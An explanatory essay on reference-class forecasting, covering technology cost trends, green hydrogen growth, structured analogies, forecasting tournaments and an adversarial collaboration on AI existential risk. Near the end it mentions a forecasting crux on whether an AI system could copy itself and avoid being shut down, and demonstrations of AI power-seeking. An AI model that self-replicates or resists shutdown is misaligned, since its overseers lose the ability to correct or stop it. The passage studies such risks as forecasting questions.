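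| Comparison | Average yearly change (logarithmic) | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | −0.10 | $37 |
| Danish wind turbines | −0.04 | $67 |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | $367 |

The company would prefer to compare its reactor with solar panels, which factories also make in large numbers. A critic would prefer to compare it with nuclear power, which shares the reactor's physics and much of its regulation. The highest forecast is ten times the lowest, and error bars estimated from 53 improving technologies would not cover this disagreement.

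Farmer and Lafond also made a rougher forecast, which they hadn't tested by hindcasting, that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. In 2024 solar produced about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is a minority of the energy people use. Even if extrapolation forecasts a technology's costs well, it may not forecast how much of it people build.

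### Choosing a comparison for green hydrogen

The growth of green hydrogen depends on electrolysers, machines that split water with renewable electricity. According to H2-international, the world had about 600 megawatts of electrolyser capacity at the end of 2021, and the International Energy Agency estimated that the world would need 3,670 gigawatts by 2050 to reach net-zero emissions. That is about 6,000 times as much, which would require average growth of 35% a year for 29 years.

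Small differences in the growth rate have a large effect over so many years. If capacity grew by a constant 25% a year, it would reach the target around 2060. At 50% it would do so in 2043, and at 100% in 2034. Growth slows as technologies spread, so capacity that started growing at these rates would reach the target later, but the dates show how much a forecast depends on which past technology the forecaster uses to estimate growth.

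In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (2022), Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues asked what would happen if electrolysers spread as fast as wind and solar power had. They simulated thousands of S-shaped growth paths, in which a technology grows slowly, then rapidly, then levels off. The abstract in the University of Melbourne's *Scaling up green hydrogen supply* gives at least a 75% chance that green hydrogen will provide less than 1% of final energy through 2030 in the European Union and through 2035 worldwide.

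This choice of class is harder to dismiss as motivated than most. Wind and solar have grown faster than other energy technologies, so the researchers chose a comparison that favoured hydrogen and still found that it would be scarce. *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?*, which the researchers wrote for Carbon Brief, adds that even if 30% of the projects then at the feasibility stage were built on time, meeting the 2030 target could require capacity to double every year after 2024, a rate no energy technology had reached.

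Odenweller and colleagues also looked at cases of unusually rapid growth, including some outside energy, and concluded that emergency measures could produce a much earlier breakthrough for green hydrogen, as pv magazine's *Short-term scarcity, long-term uncertainty weighing on green hydrogen* (2022) reports. Renewable Carbon lists some of these cases: American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China, internet hosts and smartphones.

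These examples grew fast for different reasons, and not all of those reasons apply to hydrogen. The American government ordered the wartime ships and paid for them whether or not they were profitable. People could buy smartphones one at a time, but hydrogen producers need customers with suitable equipment and pipelines to reach them, and nobody wants to invest first. Smartphones are therefore a poor guide unless someone has solved this problem. The wartime comparison is more relevant, but only if governments are willing to act as they would in a war.

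The right reference class for hydrogen depends partly on policies that governments have yet to choose. A minister's own policy affects whether wind power or wartime shipbuilding is the better comparison, so her forecast of hydrogen's growth has to account for that policy as well as for electrolysers. In the meantime, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Green hydrogen* recommends giving priority to uses with no good alternative, such as steelmaking, and not delaying electric cars or heat pumps in the hope that hydrogen will become plentiful.

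Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) used the growth of wind power in the 2000s and nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s to set limits on the growth of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and puts it underground. Only about 10% of the climate scenarios they examined stayed within these limits, and almost all of those stored less than 600 billion tonnes by 2100. The limit roughly doubled when they assumed that no planned project would fail and that carbon capture would grow as fast as the equipment power stations use to remove sulphur from their smoke. Because they changed both assumptions at once, the choice of comparison technology explains only part of the difference.

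### When AI forecasts turned out too low

Few long-range technology forecasts have reached their deadlines, but some about AI have. A tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 included questions about how well AI systems would do on several tests by the middle of the decade. On four of these questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to results as good as those that occurred, and subject experts gave 24.6%. The largest miss was on whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

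Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four results, so someone who misjudged those improvements would have missed on every question. The four misses are therefore closer to one large error than to four independent ones, which makes them weaker evidence.

The forecasters may have forecast too low because they used the wrong reference class, either by remembering decades of broken promises about AI or by extending a trend from years when progress was slower. But they could also have decided from the details that language models were bad at proofs, or not known about the latest research. We can't tell from the error alone which of these happened.

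The size of the Olympiad forecast is a small clue to how the superforecasters made it. Someone who applied Laplace's rule to a record of only failures would need more than 40 of them to get down to 2.3%. Few people could list that many comparable attempts, so many of the superforecasters probably used something besides a simple count. An extrapolated trend, or a belief about what language models can't do, could easily produce such a low number.

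To trace the error to a reference class, we would need to know which past cases each forecaster used and whether a different class available in 2022 would have led to a better forecast. We would also have to choose that alternative class without looking at the results. Anyone can run this test on Davidson's forecast because he published his classes and his formula. If a forecaster submits only a probability, we can measure the error but can't tell whether the reference class caused it.

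## Gathering and combining comparisons before reading off an answer

Several methods make it harder for a forecaster to pick a convenient comparison by having her list the candidates before she works out what they imply, or by having someone else turn them into a forecast. Most of these methods control only one step, such as searching for cases, judging their similarity or calculating the forecast, so preferences can still affect the other steps.

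### Structured analogies

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a comparison with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar site. They looked no further, although Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (working paper 2004, journal article 2007), Green and Armstrong suspect that people often search this way, stopping once they find an analogy that supports their forecast.

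In their method, an administrator writes a short description of the new case, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases. The administrator then recruits other experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible without considering how similar they are to the new case, then rates the similarity of each from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. The administrator then applies a rule to get the forecast.

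One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telephone company, listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Each analogy suggested a different outcome. The rule was to use the highest-rated analogy, so the forecast was that the bid would succeed at about the price offered.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, including a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery and two countries quarrelling over a dam. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 46% for forecasts from structured analogies and 28% expected from guessing at random among the listed outcomes. Accuracy reached 60% when experts had thought of at least two analogies and directly experienced the closest one, but this figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

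The researchers didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. Structured analogies took more effort, so the experts who completed the task may have been more careful or better informed. Experts who could think of two analogies may also have understood the conflict better for other reasons. But long experience doesn't explain the result, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

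None of the eight questions was about whether a new technology would succeed. The closest was about how many plants a manufacturer would build after considering an expensive new technology. On that question, 38% of the 8 forecasts from structured analogies were right, compared with 36% of the 14 from unaided experts. Green and Armstrong also mention an earlier test in which a similar method for forecasting sales during promotions was no more accurate than an experienced buyer.

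The fixed rule made it harder to dismiss an unwelcome comparison at the last moment. After rating their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts. In the 22 cases where these contradicted the analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

The choice of rule also affected accuracy. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that used every analogy instead of only the closest, and the resulting forecasts were right 39% or 40% of the time. They had chosen their main rule before testing it, so they didn't select the best of five. But any of the other rules would have cut the advantage over unaided judgement by about half.

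An expert with a preference can still steer the result, because he knows how each analogy turned out when he lists and rates it. If he wanted the telephone company's shareholders to get a higher price, he could have given the government merger a 9. One remedy, which Green and Armstrong didn't test, would be for a second person to rate the analogies from descriptions that leave out the outcomes.

### Similarity ratings from cinema-goers

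Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested two ways of replacing a few familiar analogies with a larger reference class. In one test using film revenues, forecasts based on similarity ratings were better than those from regression models based on features such as a film's budget.

In its simplest form, a similarity-based forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes:

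forecast = (*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Here *y* is the revenue of a past film and *s* is its similarity to the new one. Suppose three films earned $20 million, $50 million and $110 million, and their similarity ratings are 8, 5 and 2. The plain average is $60 million. The weighted average is lower, at $42 million, because the highest-earning film resembles the new one least.

Dan Lovallo described the film test informally in a McKinsey podcast, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers picked 40 past films by genre, actors and story line. They showed people a poster and a short description of the new film, asked how similar it was to the past films, and gave them a free cinema ticket. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual regression variables, their forecasts had an average error of 25%. The raters had no stake in the new film, so they had much less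 reason than a producer to say that it resembled a hit.

This method can't restrain forecasters who decline to use it. Lovallo offered it to the head of a film studio, who said his forecasts were off by 100% on average and that he normally used one or two comparisons. Lovallo proposed to forecast the studio's next films and charge only if the forecasts helped. The studio head refused because he expected to be in the job for only a few years and didn't want any evidence that he should have chosen different films.

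A computer can also measure similarity. *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) describes a method that compares film scripts by genre, content and wording, and forecasts a film's revenue from the similar ones. Its mean squared error was 29% lower than the benchmark methods', so its typical error was about 16% smaller. People still chose which features of a script to measure, but they couldn't change the similarity rating of one inconvenient film without changing the method for all of them.

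The other test by Lovallo and colleagues concerned private equity, in which investors buy companies and later sell them. A reference class again did better than a few analogies the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity team forecast a return of about 50% on a current investment, then filled in a table of similar investments. The team's forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which draws on a popular book's account of Lovallo's research, reports instead that investors forecast returns 50% higher for their own deals than for outside ones, and lowered their forecasts when they noticed the gap.

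Both versions suggest that investors were too hopeful about their own deals. But neither a gap between two forecasts nor a change of mind shows which forecast is more accurate. To find out, researchers have to wait until the investors sell the companies.

### Several classes at once

In the interview on Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised forecasters to pick more than one reference class and compare the statistics. If the classes agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. Comparing classes makes it harder to stop at the first welcome base rate, but the forecaster's preference can still influence the extra thinking.

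Averaging the classes avoids some of the bias from picking one. In the earlier example of a technology that would take 40 years, the shortest of five independent estimates was typically about 18. The geometric mean of all five would be centred on 40 years and fall between 29 and 55 about two thirds of the time. This only works if the forecaster includes every class she considered. If she looked at ten and averaged the five shortest estimates, she would get about 24 years, and could truthfully say that she had combined five reference classes.

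Classes also differ in relevance, so a forecaster may want to weight some more heavily. Suppose a company asks whether a tenth of homes will have its new type of battery within 15 years. All the figures below are invented.

| Reference class | Base rate | Equal weights | Enthusiast's weights | Sceptic's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliances | 60% | 33.3% | 60% | 15% |
| Home energy equipment | 30% | 33.3% | 25% | 25% |
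| Products that needed new building rules | 15% | 33.3% | 15% | 60% |
| **Combined forecast** | | **35%** | **46%** | **26%** |

The enthusiast says people will buy the battery as they buy fridges, while the sceptic says nothing will happen until the building rules change. Both have used all three reference classes and can defend the weights they gave them, yet one forecast is nearly twice the other.

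They could agree on a minimum weight for each class before seeing the base rates. If there are *k* classes, each with a weight of at least *m*, the most that someone can do is put all the remaining weight on a favourite class with base rate *r*:

forecast = (1 − *km*) × *r* + *km* × (average base rate)

With a minimum weight of 20%, the enthusiast can get no higher than 45% and the sceptic no lower than 27%. Without a minimum, they could reach 60% and 15%.

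Equal weights don't remove the problem either, because someone still decides what to count as a separate class. If the enthusiast adds kitchen appliances, with a base rate of 65%, the equal-weight forecast rises from 35% to 42.5%. The new class adds little information, since most of its members were already counted as household appliances.

A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* made a similar objection. He wanted to weight each class by its relevance and by whether its biases offset those of the others, but thought the set of possible classes was too poorly defined for this. Even ten companies' shares can form 1,023 different groups, before anyone chooses a period of history. The few classes a forecaster thinks of are a biased sample of the possible classes, so he advised widening the range of uncertainty.

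David Manheim, who wrote the post, replied that weights are better than nothing but that a good model matters more. His example was Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 after spending 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. Averaging past prices would be silly. If we assume instead that a price moves unpredictably up or down from its current level, the useful history is how much share prices usually move, and the choice of similar companies matters less. Manheim says he did much better on such questions than superforecasters who built models from past prices, because he used the forecast implied by the prices of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). This is his own recollection, and few new technologies have a market whose prices imply a forecast.

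A motivated forecaster can also choose a model that gives the answer they want. But others can check a model's claims, whereas a 60% weight on household appliances is hard to prove wrong.

### Choosing the class by its record

With enough data, forecasters can choose the class that would have given the best forecasts in the past. Cheng proposed that courts use a statistical criterion in a similar way. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that people choose cases subjectively both in structured analogies and in the tests by Lovallo and colleagues, so they may use whichever cases come to mind most easily.

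Theising and colleagues used 303,628 yearly records from 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019. To forecast a firm's sales growth, their program searched for earlier records with a similar value of one characteristic, such as the firm's operating margin (the share of its sales revenue left after operating costs). The forecast was the full distribution of those firms' later growth. Each reference class needed at least 20 members.

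They tried 27 characteristics, three class sizes and four lengths of history, and checked which combinations gave the best-calibrated forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of firms should grow more slowly than the slowest tenth of their class, half should grow more slowly than the median, and so on. For growth over one year, the best characteristic was the change in operating margin over the previous six years. Forecasts based on it missed by an average of only 0.17 percentage points across nine such checks.

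Analysts usually compare a firm with others in the same industry. This was the worst method for forecasts of one, three and five years, though it did better over ten. An obvious reference class may therefore be a poor one.

As with the hospital's risk models, however, good calibration across all firms doesn't guarantee a good forecast for one firm. If growth rates were spread in much the same way every year, a class containing every firm would also be well calibrated, but it would give a fast-growing retailer and a failing one the same forecast.

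Theising and colleagues, for example, compared their forecast for Amazon's sales growth in the year after 2018 with those of 43 analysts, who expected between 14% and 23%. Those estimates lay between the 77th and 88th percentiles of the reference class, and the researchers thought the analysts should have good reasons for such optimism. Amazon's sales grew by about 20% in 2019. One high result doesn't discredit the class, since some firms have to land in its upper part, but the analysts evidently knew something about Amazon that its change in operating margin didn't show.

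Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, matched firms on several characteristics at once and improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead he forecast. Easton, Kapons and colleagues, in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, matched firms by their recent earnings. This simple method forecast the next year's earnings more accurately than both popular regression models and more complicated versions of the same method.

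Once an analyst has chosen a criterion, she can't drop an embarrassing firm from the class. She could still look for a criterion that produces the class she wants, but the record of past forecasts makes a bad criterion easy to spot if many cases have resolved. Suppose one selection rule always gives a technology a 30% chance of success, another always gives 58%, and one of them is right. On average, it would take about 19 resolved technologies for the record to favour the right rule by 20 to 1. If the rules gave 30% and 40%, it would take about 140. Comparing hundreds of rules would require even more.

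The method also assumes that the relation between the characteristic and the outcome stays much the same over time, which is what people dispute about an unusual technology. The records have to include failures. Only 48% of firms in the data still had a sales figure ten years later, so the ten-year classes leave out firms that disappeared. A history of technology compiled from successful products would have the same gap.

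### Official uplifts for public projects

A government can take the choice of reference class away from the people who want a project approved. British transport planners must use a reference class, and *The outside view* mentions the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail among the projects for which they have used Flyvbjerg's data. This requirement is understandable because sponsors' cost forecasts have often been too low.

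Flyvbjerg's 2006 article explains the calculation. Planners make their own estimate and add an uplift, a percentage taken from past overruns on projects of the same type. For railways, the uplift was 40% if the government accepted an even chance of going over budget and 57% if it accepted only a 20% chance. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%. A planned tram line in Edinburgh had a basic estimate of £255 million, which its planners had raised to £320 million to allow for problems. Adding the official rail uplifts to the basic estimate gave £357 million or £400 million.

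Planners can't replace an unflattering class with one they prefer, but they still produce the basic estimate to which the uplift is applied. If they believe that ministers will pay no more than £320 million, they can reach that figure by cutting the basic estimate to £229 million and adding the 40% uplift. They may also be able to argue that the project is of a type with a lower uplift. A busway with its own track and a basic estimate of £100 million would need a budget of £115 million as a road but £140 million as a railway.

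The uplifts come from forecasts that planners made before they had an uplift to anticipate, so the Lucas critique applies. The old uplift becomes too small if planners respond by lowering their estimates and too large if they become more cautious, in which case project managers may find ways to spend the spare money. A record of past overruns therefore can't show whether the policy works. A good test would compare final costs with uplifted budgets on later projects and check whether planners' own estimates changed when the rule came in. Edinburgh's experience isn't such a test, because the city eventually built a different route from the one in this forecast, at a cost of about £776 million.

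A funding agency could copy the arrangement for technology forecasting by publishing base rates for broad types of technology and requiring applicants to start from them. Applicants would then have an incentive to argue about which type their technology belongs to, and a genuinely new technology might not fit any of them.

### Fixing the class in advance

In the McKinsey podcast, Lovallo advises teams to get everyone, including the most senior decision maker, to agree on the reference cases before seeing the answer. Otherwise a manager who dislikes the result can send the team back to find other cases. He and his sister, who was buying his share of what their parents had left, had likewise agreed to settle on a set of comparisons first and let these determine the price. A buyer and a seller have opposite interests, so a comparison that both accept in advance is unlikely to favour either of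 them strongly.

Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by publishing their plan of analysis before they see the data. A technology forecaster could publish the rule for including cases, the outcome she will count, the date from which she will measure and the formula she will use. Other people would then notice if she stopped gathering cases at a convenient moment or changed the rule for including them after a disappointing result.

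Scientists often preregister before the data exist, but the history of technology is already available. Committing to solar panels as a comparison proves nothing if the forecaster already knows that they became cheap quickly. The commitment means more if she chooses a rule whose results she can't easily guess and another person finds the cases. For example, she might include every energy device that had a working prototype between 1950 and 1990 and that a factory could make as a complete unit. She may know a few famous members of this class, but probably not its base rate.

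EMI's case shows how easily hindsight can influence the choice of reference class. The music company developed the first CT scanner in the 1970s, took about five years to release it, and eventually left the market after making losses. Lovallo suggests that reference classes of new medical technologies and of firms new to the field would have implied a low chance of success. That may be true, but he chose these classes knowing that EMI had failed. If it had succeeded, a writer could have compared it with other companies that owned the key invention.

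Gathering a large reference class need not take long. McKinsey Quarterly reports that Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, assembled 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns in little more than 36 hours to inform American strategy in Iraq. Lovallo himself has given the time as 48 hours and as 72 hours. All three figures are short for a decision of that importance, though a list compiled so quickly will over-represent the best-known wars.

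### Showing every defensible answer

When people can't agree on a reference class, a forecaster can report the result under each one. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results. Davidson's forecast for artificial general intelligence by 2036 is easy to treat this way because he published his formula. The table shows the formula's results for three values of the chance of success in the first year of research and two starting dates.

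| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11.9% |

Someone who quoted only the 11.9% could defend both the starting date and the first-year chance behind it, but the table shows that it is the highest of six answers. The first-year chance affects the answer much more than the starting date does, so further argument about the first-year chance would be most useful. Averaging the six answers as if they were independent would be a mistake, since they all use the same formula and nearly the same history.

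The full range of answers can settle a decision even when it doesn't settle the forecast. If a precaution would be worth taking at a 1% chance, it is worth taking under all six answers. If it would be worth taking only above 5%, the choice of class still matters, and the table shows who has to be persuaded of what.

A forecaster can still bias a multiverse analysis by deciding which choices count as reasonable. In the dispute over immigration research, the two sides ran different sets of models and reached opposite conclusions. Opponents could reduce this problem by drawing up the list of reference classes together, or by letting each side add a fixed number that the other can't remove.

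A language model can draft dozens of candidate classes in a minute, so making a long list takes much less work. A Simple Model suggests that AI might serve as a disinterested third party when investors look for comparisons, but notes that it has its own biases and sometimes invents things. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs, and the agents reached different results from the same data, so a forecaster who mentions the answer she hopes for may get a list that favors it. She would do better to describe the technology without giving her forecast, confirm that every case on the list exists, and keep the result of each request. If she can ask twenty times and publish only the list she likes best, she is as free to pick favorable comparisons as she was before.

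## Training, scoring and organised disagreement

Some safeguards act on the forecaster herself, while rules for listing and combining comparisons leave her wishes unchanged. A course can teach her to look for base rates, and a tournament can score her forecasts. She can also work through a question with people who disagree with her, or at least imagine what they would say.

### An hour of training

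The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Each year its forecasters chose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a lesson and others to no training (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The lesson, which took less than an hour, taught people to find comparison classes (the project's name for reference classes) and work out base rates, but also to average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice about politics.

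The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, in a version that adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. Someone who gives a missile test an 80% chance scores:

if the test happens: (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

if it doesn't: (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% gets 0.5 whether or not the event happens. The version in the hospital example counts only the first square, so its scores are half as large.

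Training improved the average score in all four years, by between 6% and 12%. In the second year, when the gain was largest, untrained forecasters averaged 0.39 and trained forecasters 0.34. On yes-or-no questions, this is like always giving the right answer a 59% chance instead of 56%. The gain is modest, but the training takes little effort, and because forecasters were randomly assigned, the training probably caused the gain. But Chang and colleagues analysed only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the comparison could be misleading if training affected who dropped out.

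However, the randomised experiment tested the lesson as a whole, so it can't show that the part about comparison classes helped. In the first year, the project gave a third group a lesson on challenging assumptions, identifying causes and imagining best and worst cases. That lesson's listed principles didn't include base rates, yet this group improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group that learned about comparison classes.

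The evidence that comparison classes in particular improve forecasts is correlational. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better forecasts. Explanations with that box ticked had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked (lower is better). But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and those who did may have been better forecasters anyway. Such figures can be misleading. Explanations with the box for reviewing past forecasts ticked had the worst average score, 1.04, probably because people review their forecasts after getting them wrong.

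Chang and colleagues also apply the lesson to the American claim, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons at the time, and 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Among Middle Eastern countries the figure was 17%. All three rates should have made the analysts less confident, but there is no record that they considered any such base rate. Even someone trained to look for base rates, though, could have chosen a class that favoured the claim, such as countries that had recently used chemical weapons, as Iraq had in the 1980s. The rate in that class would probably have been much higher.

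### What forecasters' explanations show

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) examined what forecasters wrote, because a ticked box is a poor record of what someone was thinking. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong-un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is a rough use of a comparison class.

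The researchers trained a program on 100 pairs of explanations, where only one explanation in each pair used a comparison class. The program uses words such as "average", "past" and "highest" to estimate the probability that an explanation contains a comparison class. Its estimates correlated at 0.52 with human ratings.

Forecasters whose explanations contained more comparison classes, as measured by the program, tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project. Squared, these correlations suggest that using comparison classes accounts for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Forecasters who wrote longer explanations included more comparison classes and also tended to be more accurate, but length was the weaker predictor. In the project's fourth year, the program's estimates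 had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the boxes forecasters ticked.

Training also made people write more like users of comparison classes. After allowing for explanation length, it raised the program's estimate of comparison-class use by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small change, though Karvetski and colleagues call it strong, and it may partly reflect vocabulary people picked up in the lesson.

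This research provides little evidence about motivated choice, because the program detects whether an explanation uses a comparison class, not whether the class is a good one. An enthusiast who cites factory-made energy technologies and a sceptic who cites all energy technologies could both score highly.

An employer might try to prevent convenient choices of reference class by rewarding forecasters for good reasoning. In the fourth year, the project told some trained forecasters that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the guidelines. This added about 21 words to an explanation but had only a weak effect on accuracy. Requiring a base rate in every forecast may likewise make forecasts longer without improving them much.

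### How scoring penalises a convenient class

Scoring rewards the forecaster for choosing whichever class predicts best. Suppose that 30% of new energy technologies succeed, and a forecaster gives each one the same probability *p*. Her average Brier score over many technologies will be:

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 2 × (*p* − 0.3)²

The first term is 0.42. It comes from chance, and she can't reduce it without knowing more about each technology. The second term is the penalty for using the wrong rate. It is zero if she says 30%, and 0.157 if she relies on a more flattering class and says 58%. Because the penalty depends on the square of the error, scoring discourages large biases much more than small ones. If she raises her forecast only to 35%, the penalty is 0.005.

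Even a large bias can go unnoticed for a while by chance, because the 58% forecast scores better than the 30% forecast whenever a technology succeeds. After 20 technologies, it still has an 11% chance of having the better overall score.

Scoring works only on people who care about their scores. The Good Judgment Project let its forecasters see how they ranked and paid them up to $250 a year in gift certificates for taking part. A founder who can raise millions with a 58% forecast has little reason to care about her ranking.

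The incentive to be accurate is weaker still when the outcome is decades away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to studying existential risk because of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A forecaster who agreed to pay $1,000 in 30 years if she turned out to be wrong could cover the debt by putting aside about $230 today at 5% interest. Most forecasters risk only their reputations, and many will have retired before anyone can check their forecasts.

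#### Explaining away a miss

Forecasters can also keep a favourite theory after the result is known. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over many years and asked some of them about predictions that had failed. They often defended their reasoning. Some said the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said they had made the right mistake, because the opposite error would have been worse. Experts whose predictions had come true put less weight on such arguments, although they might have been lucky.

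Forecasters can use the same defences to protect a reference class. An enthusiast who compared a new reactor with solar panels and expected it to be cheap by 2020 can say the comparison was right and only the date was wrong. A sceptic who compared it with older nuclear plants can dismiss an unexpected success as the result of a subsidy.

Some of these excuses are true. If a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about a fifth of them should fail to happen, so one failure doesn't show that she used the wrong class. An excuse becomes suspicious when she uses it only for her failures. If a subsidy disqualifies a success she didn't expect, it should also disqualify the subsidised successes she was counting on.

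### Short-term questions as substitutes

One way to get faster feedback is to also ask long-range forecasters about the next few years and give more weight to those who are accurate. This assumes that people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* treats even the link between short-term and medium-term accuracy as an open question, and says that questions resolving in 2030 should provide evidence.

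By mid-2025, 38 short-term questions from the institute's 2022 tournament had resolved, including the ones on which forecasters had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all 38, so their records don't help much in choosing between their very different long-range forecasts.

Scoring a short-term question also can't show which of two people is the better forecaster if they give the same answer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI in the near future but disagreed about the chance that it would cause human extinction.

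Forecasters can choose short-term questions to suit their views, just as they can choose reference classes. An enthusiast for a new home battery may propose its price in three years as the best early sign, because she expects the price to fall. A sceptic may propose the number of cities that have approved it for use indoors, because he expects few to do so. Both predictions could come true without bringing the two any closer to agreement. A question is a fair test only if both say beforehand how much each possible answer would change their long-range forecasts.

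### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Discussion seems to help on short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project put some forecasters in teams of about 15 and asked them to justify their forecasts to one another. In Karvetski and colleagues' analysis, this improved accuracy about twice as much as training did. Teams also share information, so the benefit may not have come from disagreement.

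Discussion has done much less to settle long-range disputes about AI. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. According to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), neither group materially changed the other's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute then organised an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or an annual world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives the figures below,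 which are all medians except the number of participants.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 subject experts | 11 subject experts |
| Time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
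| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The fall in the concerned group's forecast from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that the discussions worked. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The institute had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly. When researchers select people for extreme answers, some usually give less extreme ones the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them.

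Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

#### Questions that might divide the two sides

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the middle pair of participants from opposite sides, whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap to about 21.5 points.

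An example from their report shows why even a good question has so little effect. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise her forecast to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out at her current forecast:

0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1

They have to, because if she expected the answer to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already. A yes would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below the concerned group's 20%.

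The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about research on making AI systems act as intended, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

#### Two default assumptions

The groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group considered what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, and pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans got there. These are rival reference classes, although neither group had to describe them that way.

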